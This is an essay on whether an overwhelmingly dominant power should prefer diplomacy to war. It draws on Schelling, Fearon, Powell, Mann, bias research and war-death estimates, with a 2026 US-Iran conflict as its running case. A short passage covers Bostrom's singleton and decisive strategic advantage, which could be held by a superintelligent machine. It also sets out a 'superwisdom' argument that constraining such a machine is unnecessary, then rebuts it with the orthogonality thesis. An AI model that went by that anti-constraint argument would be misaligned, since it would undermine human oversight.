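# Whether a Wise Hegemon Should Prefer Peaceful Means to Military Force

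## What do wisdom, hegemony, force and peaceful means refer to here?

Whether a wise hegemon should prefer peaceful means to military force is a question in ethics that borders on international relations. A hegemon is an agent so much stronger than all others that none can defeat it, though some may still be able to hurt it. The agent is usually a state, but it could be an alliance, a world government or, in some philosophical writing, a machine. Much ordinary advice against war rests on the chance of losing, which a hegemon can mostly ignore. One argument for pursuing its aims peacefully anyway is that force does great damage beyond its target, and a wiser agent takes that damage into account. The main reply is that hegemony changes the harm force does, the alternatives to it and the risks, so the right amount of force is uncertain and need not be zero.

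The United States faced a version of this choice in November 2026. It had been at war with Iran for most of the year, with a short pause in June. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported that the president was considering new strikes just as a nuclear agreement began to look possible, with Iran's highly enriched uranium and the inspectors' lack of access as the sticking points. Iran reportedly had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, compared with the 3 to 5% that power plants need. According to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), this would make more than ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to 90%.

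The United States could bomb Iran's nuclear sites again or take the slower course of negotiating a bargain. Under the June memorandum, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Analysts consulted by Hussain (2026) in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* saw this as the old trade of nuclear curbs for sanctions relief. By the Iranian foreign minister's count, fighting resumed 15 days after the memorandum. According to unnamed sources cited by Weiss (2026) in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, a new proposal in November would let Iran keep enrichment at 3.67% but require it to dilute its 60% material and readmit inspectors. In return, Iran would reportedly get back $6 billion to $9 billion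 in frozen funds, and the United States would end its naval blockade.

### Force, coercion and peaceful means

Force is physical violence by armed means, used to destroy, seize or disable, such as bombing a centrifuge hall. Coercion is getting compliance by threatening harm, whether or not the harm follows, such as threatening to bomb the hall unless Tehran dilutes its uranium. Peaceful means are persuasion, exchange, inducement, law and institution-building, without force or the threat of it.

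The distinction between force and coercion owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he contrasts taking what you want with making someone give it to you. Brute force overcomes an enemy's strength, regardless of what he wants. Coercion is a kind of bargaining, even when it is vicious, because it relies on the enemy's wishes and fears, and it succeeds best when the violence is held in reserve. Acts that might look much the same can be either one, depending on their purpose. In Schelling's example of the American campaigns against the Comanches, hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make the survivors behave was coercion.

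Brute force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation from the other side. In Iran, bombs can wreck centrifuges and collapse tunnels, but they can't dilute uranium or show how much is left under the rubble. Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal* reports that European diplomats regarded inspectors' access to the bombed sites as a minimum requirement for any breakthrough, and that access depends on Iran's consent.

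Coercion works only if the victim knows what the coercer wants, prefers giving it to suffering the harm, and believes that giving it will spare him. Simple algebra (not Schelling's own) shows why the last condition matters. Let *c* be the victim's loss from complying, *p* the pain threatened, *q* the chance that the pain comes if he refuses, and *r* the chance that it comes even if he complies. His expected loss is *qp* if he refuses and *c* + *rp* if he complies, so he complies only if *c* is less than (*q* − *r*)*p*. If the coercer seems just as likely to strike either way, the victim has no reason to comply, however terrible the strike. In an interview relayed by enikos.gr's *Ιράν* (2026), the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was in effect complaining about *r* when he asked what the point of an agreement was if the other side broke it two months later and the war began again.

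A deal of this sort isn't peaceful just because nobody dies when it is signed. Schelling remarks that returning a hostage safely after the ransom is paid doesn't make kidnapping nonviolent. He also points to Denmark, which submitted to violence even though it came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards. The bargain offered to Iran combined peaceful means with force. The release of frozen funds is an inducement and inspection relies on law and institutions, but the blockade was an armed measure, and the whole negotiation took place under the threat of strikes.

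Whether sanctions count as peaceful is disputed. They meet the definition because they involve neither force nor the threat of it, but they are also coercive, since they work by hurting people until a government gives way. Someone who objects to force because of armed violence and physical destruction will consider sanctions peaceful, but they probably won't if their objection is to getting one's way by making people suffer.

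### Degrees of hegemony

Schelling writes that "with enough military force a country may not need to bargain," and that how much is enough depends on what the opponent has. Hegemony therefore comes in degrees, and an argument may hold at some degrees but not others.

The lowest position is that of a leading state with nuclear rivals. Schelling wrote in the 1960s that nobody believed the Russians could take Hawaii or Chicago, but nobody doubted that they could destroy people and buildings there. One side's military strength can offset the other's, but its capacity to hurt does little to reduce the other's capacity to hurt. The United States is still in this position towards Russia. It is much freer to act against Iran, but Iran can still do it some harm. According to figures carried by Ya Libnan, Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel in late February, before the war, to about $96 in mid-November,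 and American households were paying more for petrol, food and clothing as a result.

A nuclear monopoly is a stronger position. The United States held one from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and no rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons during those years. A monopolist may still lack the troops to occupy what it can destroy, and it has to expect that others are working on a bomb.

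The names of the other two degrees come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority to dominate the world completely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to the situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might do little now. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. By that standard, the American monopoly may have fallen well short.

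A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced. It can therefore come about without conquest, and an agent with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it to create a singleton. Bostrom thinks that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he warns that creating one by force is costly and risky where opponents still have significant power. He worries more that if a singleton goes bad, nobody is left outside it to compete with it, intervene or take in refugees.

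### Wisdom and intelligence

In this comparison, intelligence means skill in finding means to an end, whatever the end is. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his book on superintelligent machines, includes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals. The thesis is about machines, but the examples of clever conquerors in history make it plausible for people too.

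Wisdom is good judgement about ends as well as means, with foresight, patience and confidence in one's beliefs that matches the evidence. In *De Officiis* (*On Duties*, 44 BC), Cicero warns those who seek the truth against treating the unknown as known, and advises them to spend time and attention weighing the evidence. A president who felt sure that bombs had dealt with a stockpile no inspector had seen would be making the mistake Cicero describes.

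It is harder to decide how much goodness the definition of wisdom should include. Cicero treats wisdom as the virtue concerned with truth and assigns the duty not to harm others to justice, though he says the virtues are interwoven. Erasmus goes further in *The Education of a Christian Prince* (1516), giving the highest rank to the wisdom that teaches a prince to rule beneficently. If the definition included a love of peace, a wise hegemon would prefer peace by definition, and there would be nothing to argue about. The question stays open only if the definition includes real concern for the people one's actions affect and leaves the choice of means that serve them best to be decided by evidence.

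Bostrom also speaks of a "wise singleton", but he means much less by "wise". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, the word there means patient and savvy about existential risks, which are threats to the survival or long-term prospects of a civilisation. He uses the phrase to test whether an agent with a given set of abilities could eventually take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient and careful and had no opponents. The threshold appears to be low, and present human intelligence would already pass it. An agent can be wise in this sense without having good goals or treating those it rules well.

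The prudence of the realist school of international relations is thin in a different way. *Wise International Decisions* (Colonomos, 2008) describes the classical view that leaders are prudent in so far as they don't attack bigger states likely to defeat them. A hegemon faces no bigger state, so this kind of prudence gives it no reason to hold back. Any reason it has must come from wisdom in the fuller sense.

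### How strong a preference?

"A wise hegemon should prefer peaceful means" can express any of three claims, which people often confuse when they argue about it. It may mean that peaceful means usually have better results, which is compatible with bombing Iran if Iran is an exception. It may mean that there is a presumption in favour of peaceful means which evidence can defeat. Then whoever wants to bomb has the burden of proof, and the hegemon should not bomb if the evidence is unclear. Pragmatic pacifism, which opposes war because of its harm and uncertain benefits, defends a strong presumption of this kind, while under just war theory, force must be necessary and proportionate. Or the sentence may mean that force is always wrong, in which case no discovery about the stockpile at Isfahan could justify bombing.

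The two more modest claims are old. Cicero says that disputes can be settled by discussion or by physical force, that discussion is proper to human beings and force to beasts, and that we may use force only when discussion isn't available. He holds that the only excuse for going to war is to live in peace unharmed, and that a war is just only if it follows a demand for satisfaction or a warning, and has been formally declared. A few pages earlier, he endorses the rule that we shouldn't do something when we doubt whether it is right, which comes close to stating a presumption. But he accepts the razing of Carthage and Numantia, though he wishes Rome had spared Corinth, and he allows wars for supremacy if the cause is just and the fighting is less bitter. He was writing as a citizen of Rome, the nearest thing the ancient Mediterranean had to a hegemon.

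Erasmus was writing for the young prince who soon became the Emperor Charles V. He says a good prince should never go to war unless he has tried every other means and cannot avoid it. He recommends arbitration by bishops, abbots, scholars or magistrates, and reckons that princes could keep the peace for a tenth of what they spend on fighting. He also advises the prince to work out what a war will cost and whether its object is worth that much, "even if victory is certain". This advice is the most relevant to a hegemon, which has to consider the cost of a war even when it doesn't fear losing. His essay *Against War* takes as its text the proverb that war is sweet to those who have not known it, so he expected inexperienced people to misjudge that cost. At times Erasmus comes near to condemning all war, since he doubts that any war can be called just and finds the whole teaching of Christ against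 it. But he also tells the prince to fight a war he can't avoid with as little bloodshed as possible and to end it quickly.

### The argument in premises

The case for a presumption in favour of peaceful means can run as follows. An asterisk marks each premise that hegemony might change.

1. Military force nearly always has collateral costs, that is, harms beyond its intended effect, such as civilian deaths, ruined institutions, resentment and precedent.*
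2. A wise agent counts these costs in full, whoever bears them and however late they arrive.
3. For most aims worth pursuing, some peaceful means would work well enough.*
4. Those peaceful means usually cost less than force, even allowing for delay and the risk of failure.*
5. The costs of force are more certain than its benefits, and harder to reverse.*
6. Where the evidence doesn't settle whether force would do better, a wise agent avoids the surer and less reversible harm.
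7. So a wise agent, hegemon or not, starts from a presumption in favour of peaceful means and uses force only when the evidence defeats it.

Without the premises about certainty and doubt, the argument supports only the claim that peaceful means are usually better, not an absolute ban on military force.

Hegemony could strengthen or weaken the marked premises. Collateral harm may shrink because nobody can retaliate on a large scale, or grow because everyone copies the precedent the hegemon sets. A hegemon can offer more in a bargain, but a weaker party is less able to hold it to its word. It can wait because no rival is about to overtake it, though it may also be able to achieve overnight by force what would take years of diplomacy. It is more likely to win, but not necessarily more likely to benefit from winning. The premises about counting every harm and acting under doubt describe wisdom,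 and they hold at any level of power unless holding unchecked power for a long time impairs the holder's judgement.

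## Why is a settlement usually better than a fight, and which wars would wisdom prevent?

The argument for peaceful means assumed that they usually work well enough and bring smaller losses than force. The best general reason to believe this comes from bargaining theory. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that war uses up things both sides would have liked to keep. Both would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the fighting produced. So the fact that each government expected to gain from a war isn't enough to explain it. Something must also have kept them from reaching a deal that both would have preferred.

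### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a good worth 1, such as a territory, and that a settlement would give A a share *x* and B the remaining 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. War also inflicts a loss of *a* on A and *b* on B, both greater than zero. A's expected result from fighting is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *a*, which is *p* − *a*, so A prefers any share above that to war. B's expected result is 1 − *p* − *b*, so B prefers a settlement as long as *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any *x* between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This range has width *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting inflicts losses on both sides.

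Suppose *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15. A expects 0.50 from war and B expects 0.25, and the war destroys the remaining 0.25. Any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 leaves both better off than war would. If they split the good 60 to 40, in line with their chances of winning, each side keeps exactly what it would have lost in the war.

Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of winning. The same number of deaths may be small relative to a country's survival but enormous relative to control of a reef, so the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war tends to be wide when the stakes are low.

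The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2009), questioned his colleague Robin Hanson's claim that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. Caplan objected that some people may have a comparative advantage in conflict. Some do, but their advantage gets them a better settlement and still leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8 and the costs stay the same, A won't take less than 0.70, but B will now let it have up to 0.95.

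Fearon's argument for this requires three assumptions. There must be a true probability of winning that both sides could in principle agree on. Neither side can prefer gambling for everything to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff (he allows that Hitler may have). And whatever the sides are disputing must be divisible.

Most disputes between states end without a war, and the wars that historians study are the cases where bargaining failed. In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, the sociologist Michael Mann (2023) draws on wars from the Roman Republic and ancient China to the present. He finds that years of peace have far outnumbered years of war everywhere, and that states have mostly settled their conflicts by negotiation or kept complaining about them without fighting.

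### Bluffs and miscalculations

Sometimes the two sides disagree about who would win. With the costs from the example, if A puts its own chance at 0.6 while B puts A's chance at only 0.3, A won't take less than 0.50 and B won't give more than 0.45, so no deal looks better than war to both. In general, the range of acceptable deals disappears once A's estimate is higher than B's by more than *a* + *b*.

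Wisdom helps a good deal here, because an agent whose confidence matches the evidence won't overrate its army and will treat a rival's readiness to fight as a hint that the rival may know something the agent doesn't. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so any disagreement must come from something one knows and the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but they often have good reasons not to.

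Japan and Russia were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds if it attacked at once. The Japanese had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and revealing their plans would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

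Asking a rival whether it would fight doesn't help much either, because a government that wouldn't fight has reason to say it would. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had discounted such warnings, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To be believable, a threat has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer wouldn't accept. Mobilising an army is a threat of that kind, but it can also bring on the war.

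Some of these wars don't involve a mistake. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that war would do 0.15 of damage to B and a 20% chance that it would do only 0.05. (Fearon proves the general result, but these numbers are not his.) A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.75, which the tougher B will fight over. The bigger demand is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70 to A, so A will make it and run a one-in-five risk of war, even if it has judged the odds perfectly. More foresight wouldn't change this, but concern for the people affected would. If A counted B's losses like its own, it would ask for 0.65, because the extra 0.10 would come out of B's share, while a war with the tougher B would destroy 0.15 in total.

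A weak side may also fight a war it expects to lose. Fearon cites the Finns and the Chechens, who fought much larger powers partly to show that they were hard to subjugate. Even a wise hegemon can face an opponent who reasons this way.

Hidden information doesn't make war certain, though. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If so, even a very wise agent will sometimes be unable to tell which of its crises will lead to war.

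### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Expecting to meet again doesn't make their promises more reliable, because the one who gets shot won't be able to retaliate.

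The same thing can happen between states when striking first is a big advantage. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks and 0.45 when B does, striking first is worth 0.30, which is more than the 0.25 the two sides together lose by fighting. Then at least one side will prefer to attack, however the good is divided. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that July.

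He thinks preventive war is more common. Suppose the good yields 1 this year and 1 next year, and the winner of a war keeps both. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.8 next year.

- If B fights now, it expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.15 = 1.25.
- If B waits, A will be able to demand 0.95 next year and leave B with 0.05. Even if A lets B have the whole good this year, B ends up with only 1.05.

So B attacks, even though both would prefer an arrangement in which A takes 0.3 each year. B would have 1.4, and A would have 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. The arrangement fails because A will have no reason to stick to it next year. B attacks because it correctly foresees this, and A has not misjudged anything either, so better foresight would not prevent this war.

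Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, arise in much the same way. War can follow when power shifts quickly and the shift is larger than the surplus the two sides could divide if they stayed at peace.

Powell also complains that theorists rely too heavily on missing information to explain war. In the standard models, a government that knew exactly what its rival would settle for would always grant it rather than fight. That doesn't fit the 1930s, when the British became less willing to satisfy Hitler as they learned more about him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on the East, "I confess that I don't see any way of accommodating him." Better judgement about Hitler might have changed when the war began, but it wouldn't have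 made his promises credible.

Powell adds that a state may also fight if deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Anyone who would rather bomb Iran's enrichment sites than monitor them for decades is making this kind of comparison.

Whether wisdom can solve a commitment problem depends on who has it. Fearon assumes that A will take all it can get next year. A wise A that keeps its word wouldn't do that, and if B could be sure of this, it would have no reason to attack. But a greedy A would make the same promises, so B still has to work out which kind of A it is dealing with. Iran had the same difficulty with American promises.

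A wise A can make cheating harder or less rewarding. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this may save it from attack, and he suggests that the old European practice of compensating rivals for one's own gains worked this way. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising power that deliberately keeps up trade barriers. The barriers make everyone poorer, but they also reduce what the declining power could gain by attacking now. This works only if the barriers do enough damage and the rising power prefers the loss to a war. Liu and Wen apply the model to American trade with China, arguing that the barriers removed when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 had been helping to keep the peace. One case that fits is weak evidence for the model, but the model does show how a wasteful settlement can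 still be better than fighting.

### Things that can't be divided

Fearon thinks there are few goods that nobody can divide. Even two princes who want the same throne could take turns, though he remarks that this doubtless occurred to no one in the dispute over the Spanish succession that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Governments can also pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

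Powell takes the lottery idea further. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds. A would then expect 0.60 instead of the 0.50 it expects from war, B would expect 0.40 instead of 0.25, and nobody would have to die. Both sides do better with the lottery whenever war would cause them losses, even if the good can't be divided. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and could fight anyway, so Powell classes these cases as commitment problems too.

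A wise negotiator might find a payment or a trade that others had missed. Domestic opposition is often the harder obstacle, because nationalism has made selling or swapping territory much more dangerous for a leader than it was for an eighteenth-century prince. A leader may recognize that a fair bargain over a holy site is possible but that his own public would never forgive him for making it.

### Rulers who don't bear the costs

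Fearon models each state as a single person who both decides on the war and suffers from it. He acknowledges that this leaves out something important, because rulers can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

The model can include such rulers with a small change. If A's ruler personally feels a tenth of his country's costs, his minimum rises from 0.50 to 0.59. That narrows the range, but a deal at 0.65 still suits both sides. The range closes only if the ruler gains something from the war itself, such as glory or a longer stay in office. If that is worth 0.20 to him, his minimum becomes 0.79, which is more than B will give. So callousness alone doesn't produce the war, because a callous ruler would still rather have the territory without fighting for it.

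Mann thinks such rulers account for much of history. He concludes that a small circle of rulers and advisers has almost always made the decision to go to war, in democracies as well as dictatorships, gambling with other people's lives. The Roman Senate could debate a war for a whole day, but it discussed profit rather than deaths. Mann finds three recurring motives: greed, the desire for status, honour and glory, and the enjoyment of dominating others. He also cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who studied 26 twentieth-century wars and blamed them more on honour, status and revenge than on poor information or commitment problems.

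This is a serious challenge to the bargaining theorists, though Mann's charge that most wars were irrational is hard to assess. Much of his evidence is that those who start wars succeed only about half the time, but a gamble can fail without having been foolish. He also counts a draw as a loss, which is reasonable if the aim was to gain something but makes their record look worse. His better evidence is about how rulers decided to go to war. The first emperor of the Song dynasty in China probed his enemies carefully before attacking, and won. His successors launched six offensive wars, partly out of ambition, court politics and a self-righteous demand for lost lands. One succeeded, one ended in a costly draw and four were defeats.

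By definition, a wise ruler counts the losses from a war no matter who suffers them, so putting a wise person in charge would prevent these wars. It would even widen the range of acceptable settlements. If the war in the first example would also do 0.10 of harm to bystanders, a ruler who counted that harm would settle for anything above 0.40 instead of 0.50. But a rival who knew this could hold out for a deal at 0.41, so even a wise ruler has some reason to hide how much it wants peace.

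Other restraints on rulers don't depend on their wisdom. In the wars Mann studied in post-independence Latin America, the states that started them lost six and won two, and all eight rulers responsible lost office. Later rulers there became more careful.

### Do our minds favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, then a graduate student in government, argued that ordinary errors of judgement also push leaders towards war. They listed the biases that psychologists had found in 40 years of research and reported that every one favoured hawks. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* explains several of these biases with Renshon's help.

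Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than accept a sure loss of $890, although the gamble loses $900 on average. Renshon compared this to the debate about leaving Iraq, where withdrawal looked like certain defeat and sending more troops offered some hope of victory. People also feel a loss about two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, so if two countries each agree to scrap 100 missiles, both may think they are getting the worse of the deal.

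Another bias is explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. In an experiment from the 1960s, students listened to speeches for and against Castro. They knew the experimenters had told the speakers which side to take, but they still rated those who spoke for him as more left-wing. Leaders who make this error will see a rival's defensive build-up as proof of hostility while excusing their own.

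In a later chapter, which Caplan quotes at length in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* (Bet On It), Kahneman and Renshon describe an experiment in which volunteers led imaginary countries in a wargame. In each of six rounds, they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Most overrated themselves beforehand, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. The chapter also reports that Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan when they believed Palestinians had written it.

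In *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that a bias can be useful. He thinks people are overconfident largely because confidence is a credible sign of ability, and he sees no reason why this should work less well in foreign policy. A nation might therefore serve its selfish interests by overrating itself, even though war is bad for the world. This may be right about a nation trying to impress its rivals, but it is a weaker defence of overconfidence in a hegemon, whose strength is plain to everyone, and it does not justify overconfidence in an agent that gives full weight to harm to others.

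Caplan's objection is more damaging. He says that Kahneman and Renshon should have asked whether each bias on their list could also favour doves, and that they didn't. Some might, since someone who is overconfident about diplomacy, or who thinks their own good intentions are obvious to everyone, may fail to prepare for an attack. Caplan's other complaints do less to help hawks. He points out that they ignored evidence that political experts forecast badly. He also points out that they left out people's tendency to say what sounds good, but that tendency can favour hawks, because "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better than a proposal to swallow one's pride.

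The claim that all known biases favour hawks is probably too strong. The evidence on overconfidence is better than the rest and bears directly on the bargaining range, since two optimistic sides can fail to see any settlement that both would prefer to war. Renshon himself doesn't think that biases are the main reason leaders go to war. Learning about biases doesn't reliably help, so a hegemon that knew the whole literature could still misjudge its enemies. Business students who had heard about overconfidence negotiated much better in one experiment, but in another, telling people about the error of blaming character rather than circumstances made them more prone to it.

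### Does intelligence lead to peace?

History has plenty of very able people who were far from peaceful, even though much of the trouble comes from poor judgement and cleverer agents might be expected to miscalculate less often and find more deals. Mann describes most of the great conquerors as intelligent megalomaniacs. The historian Ibn Khaldun, who interviewed Timur, thought him highly intelligent and addicted to argument. Timur slaughtered on a huge scale and reportedly held that the world wasn't big enough for two kings. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, two of the most brilliant men of the last century, both argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age.

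According to the "superwisdom" thesis of 2025, a superintelligent machine must also become wise. The argument is roughly that an intelligent system has to tell better from worse to improve itself, and that some things really are better than others. For example, a sphere encloses the most volume for its surface area, and hexagons divide up a plane with the least boundary. On this view, a mind that gets better at recognising such patterns will also recognise moral value, including the value of human beings. It will then be unable to keep destructive goals, so trying to constrain it is unnecessary and even dangerous.

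The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that skill at finding means doesn't settle which ends to pursue. The fact about hexagons is as useful to someone designing a prison as it is to a bee storing honey. A machine can improve itself by getting better at achieving the goals it already has, without evaluating whether it ought to have them. It could understand what people find elegant or precious without being moved by it, just as an atheist scholar can master theology without being moved by it. To show that intelligence leads to goodness, one would have to show that objective values exist and that any mind that recognised them would care about them. The examples from geometry don't establish either claim.

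The reply shows only that clever agents aren't guaranteed to be good, not that they are usually bad. A modest version of the original hope survives, because even an intelligent agent with selfish goals has reason to avoid war when it can get what it wants with fewer resources. How much this reassures the other side depends on what the agent wants.

### Efficient but not necessarily fair

Fearon's model shows that a deal can be better than war for both sides, but not that the deal is just. The range of acceptable deals depends on each side's chance of winning and the costs of fighting, not on who has a right to the good. If the territory in the first example belonged entirely to B, and A had no claim to it, A would still get at least half. When one side is much stronger, an efficient settlement may be little more than a surrender by the weaker side.

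Readers of Caplan's Econlib post argued about a possible compromise between the settlers and the Native Americans. One asked what it would have looked like, since it would have had to be hopelessly lopsided to give the settlers as much as they took. Another replied that the Native Americans would still have been better off giving up most of their land if somebody guaranteed them the rest. That may be true, but nobody could give them that guarantee, and it doesn't make taking the land any less unjust.

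The model has a further problem as a defense of peaceful means. B accepts these terms because it fears what A will do if it refuses, so the settlement rests on coercion. The bargaining argument gives a hegemon a good reason not to fight when it can settle, but that reason applies equally to settlements it gets by threatening force.

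## What does military force cost, and how often does it achieve its aim?

In the bargaining model, both sides do worse by fighting than by settling if the fighting destroys anything. How much this should matter to a hegemon depends on how much wars destroy in practice and how often the winner gets what it wanted.

### The wars after 2001

The most widely cited figures for recent American wars come from Brown University's Costs of War project. According to its *OVERVIEW*, dated 2 September 2026, violence in Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria, Yemen and other war zones had killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people by 2023, including at least 409,000 to 432,000 civilians. The project estimates that another 3.6 to 3.8 million people died indirectly, from causes such as disease and malnutrition, for a total of at least 4.5 to 4.7 million. These counts stop in 2023, so they don't include the war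 with Iran.

The wars also drove more than 38 million people from their homes, abroad or elsewhere in their own countries. The Watson Institute, which housed the project, calls this a conservative estimate and thinks the true figure could be as high as 49 to 60 million.

By the end of 2021, the United States had spent or committed itself to spending more than $8 trillion on its post-9/11 wars. Costs of War's *Findings* puts the cost of caring for veterans at between $2.2 trillion and $2.5 trillion by 2050, most of it not yet paid. The $8 trillion includes expected care for veterans but not future interest, even though the government borrowed most of the money. The project also reports that at least four times as many American service members and veterans of these wars have died by suicide as in combat.

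These totals cover everyone who died in the fighting, including people killed by the Taliban, the Islamic State and the Yemeni factions, not just those killed by American weapons. To judge the decision to invade, one would also need to know how many people would have died under the best available alternative, and nobody has that count. Afghanistan had been at war for two decades before the invasion, and its people might have gone on dying in large numbers under the Taliban if the United States had stayed out.

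### Counting indirect deaths

An indirect death is one that a war causes, but not by violent injury, such as when a child dies of cholera after shelling wrecks the water supply. Researchers can rarely trace such deaths one by one, so they usually estimate them from death rates. They subtract the death rate expected without the war from the rate during it, then multiply the difference by the population and the length of the war to get the excess deaths. Subtracting the violent deaths leaves the indirect ones.

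Suppose that a country of 20 million people has a three-year war, and that its annual death rate rises from 6 to 10 per thousand. The excess is 4 per thousand a year, or 240,000 deaths in all. If 50,000 of these were violent, the other 190,000 were indirect. But if the death rate would have risen to 7 anyway because of a drought, there were only 130,000 indirect deaths. If it would have fallen to 5 because vaccination was spreading, there were 250,000. An error of one death per thousand in the baseline changes the answer by 60,000, which is more than the number of people who died violently. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

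Baselines for measuring a war's toll are often poor where they are most needed. Afghanistan last attempted a census in 1979, and the Soviet invasion interrupted it. In Iraq, decades of war and sanctions had already damaged public health before the 2003 invasion.

*How Death Outlives War* (2023), by the anthropologist Stephanie Savell, estimated indirect deaths by multiplying Costs of War's count of violent deaths by four. The project did not measure excess deaths in each war zone. The multiplier comes from *The Many Victims of War* (2008), a chapter of a report by the Geneva Declaration Secretariat, which promoted reducing armed violence. The chapter found that in most conflicts since the early 1990s with good data, there were between three and 15 indirect deaths for every direct one, and it proposed four as a reasonable average. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was near the top of the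 range. Surveys there found 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007. Fewer than a tenth were violent, and 2.1 million came after the war had formally ended.

Savell acknowledges that this estimate is rough and, citing Wise (2017) among others, that no single ratio fits all conflicts. Indirect deaths tend to be relatively more common where people were already poor and struggling to survive. In wealthier Bosnia, about 67% of war-related deaths in the 1990s were violent, or about one indirect death for every two direct ones. Savell thinks the ratio is probably below four in Iraq and above four in Afghanistan and Yemen, and that four is therefore a sensible figure for all the war zones together.

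The total depends heavily on this choice. The table applies different ratios to the project's 905,000 to 940,000 direct deaths.

| Indirect deaths per direct death | Origin of the ratio | Indirect deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A survey of Iraq, as read by Savell | about 0.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 1.5 | A United Nations estimate for Yemen | 1.4 million | 2.3 to 2.4 million |
| 3 | Bottom of the 2008 range | 2.7 to 2.8 million | 3.6 to 3.8 million |
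| 4 | The 2008 average, used by Costs of War | 3.6 to 3.8 million | 4.5 to 4.7 million |
| 15 | Top of the 2008 range | 13.6 to 14.1 million | 14.5 to 15.0 million |

The two ratios Savell reports for particular post-2001 wars are both well below four. She considers the Iraqi ratio too low and warns that United Nations figures can be serious underestimates. She may be right, but the figure of four is then a judgement about missing evidence rather than a finding about these wars.

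The Iraqi figure also has problems. In 2013, Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in 100 places across Iraq and estimated 405,000 excess deaths between 2003 and 2011. Adding deaths among people who had fled the country brought this to about 461,000. The University of Washington announced that the true number could be between 48,000 and 751,000, but that range applies only to the estimate of 405,000.

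The economists Spagat and van Weezel reanalysed the same survey in *Half a million excess deaths in the Iraq war* (2017). They objected to combining violent and non-violent deaths before testing whether the increase was real, because a rise in violent deaths alone can make the combined increase statistically significant even if the survey provides hardly any evidence that other deaths rose. In *Estimating Indirect War Deaths Directly* (2018), they reported that the implied estimate of about 160,000 non-violent excess deaths had an uncertainty interval from minus 210,000 to plus 410,000. A negative number means that the non-violent death rate was lower during the war than before it. This can easily happen without the war saving anyone, because child mortality usually keeps falling even in countries at war.

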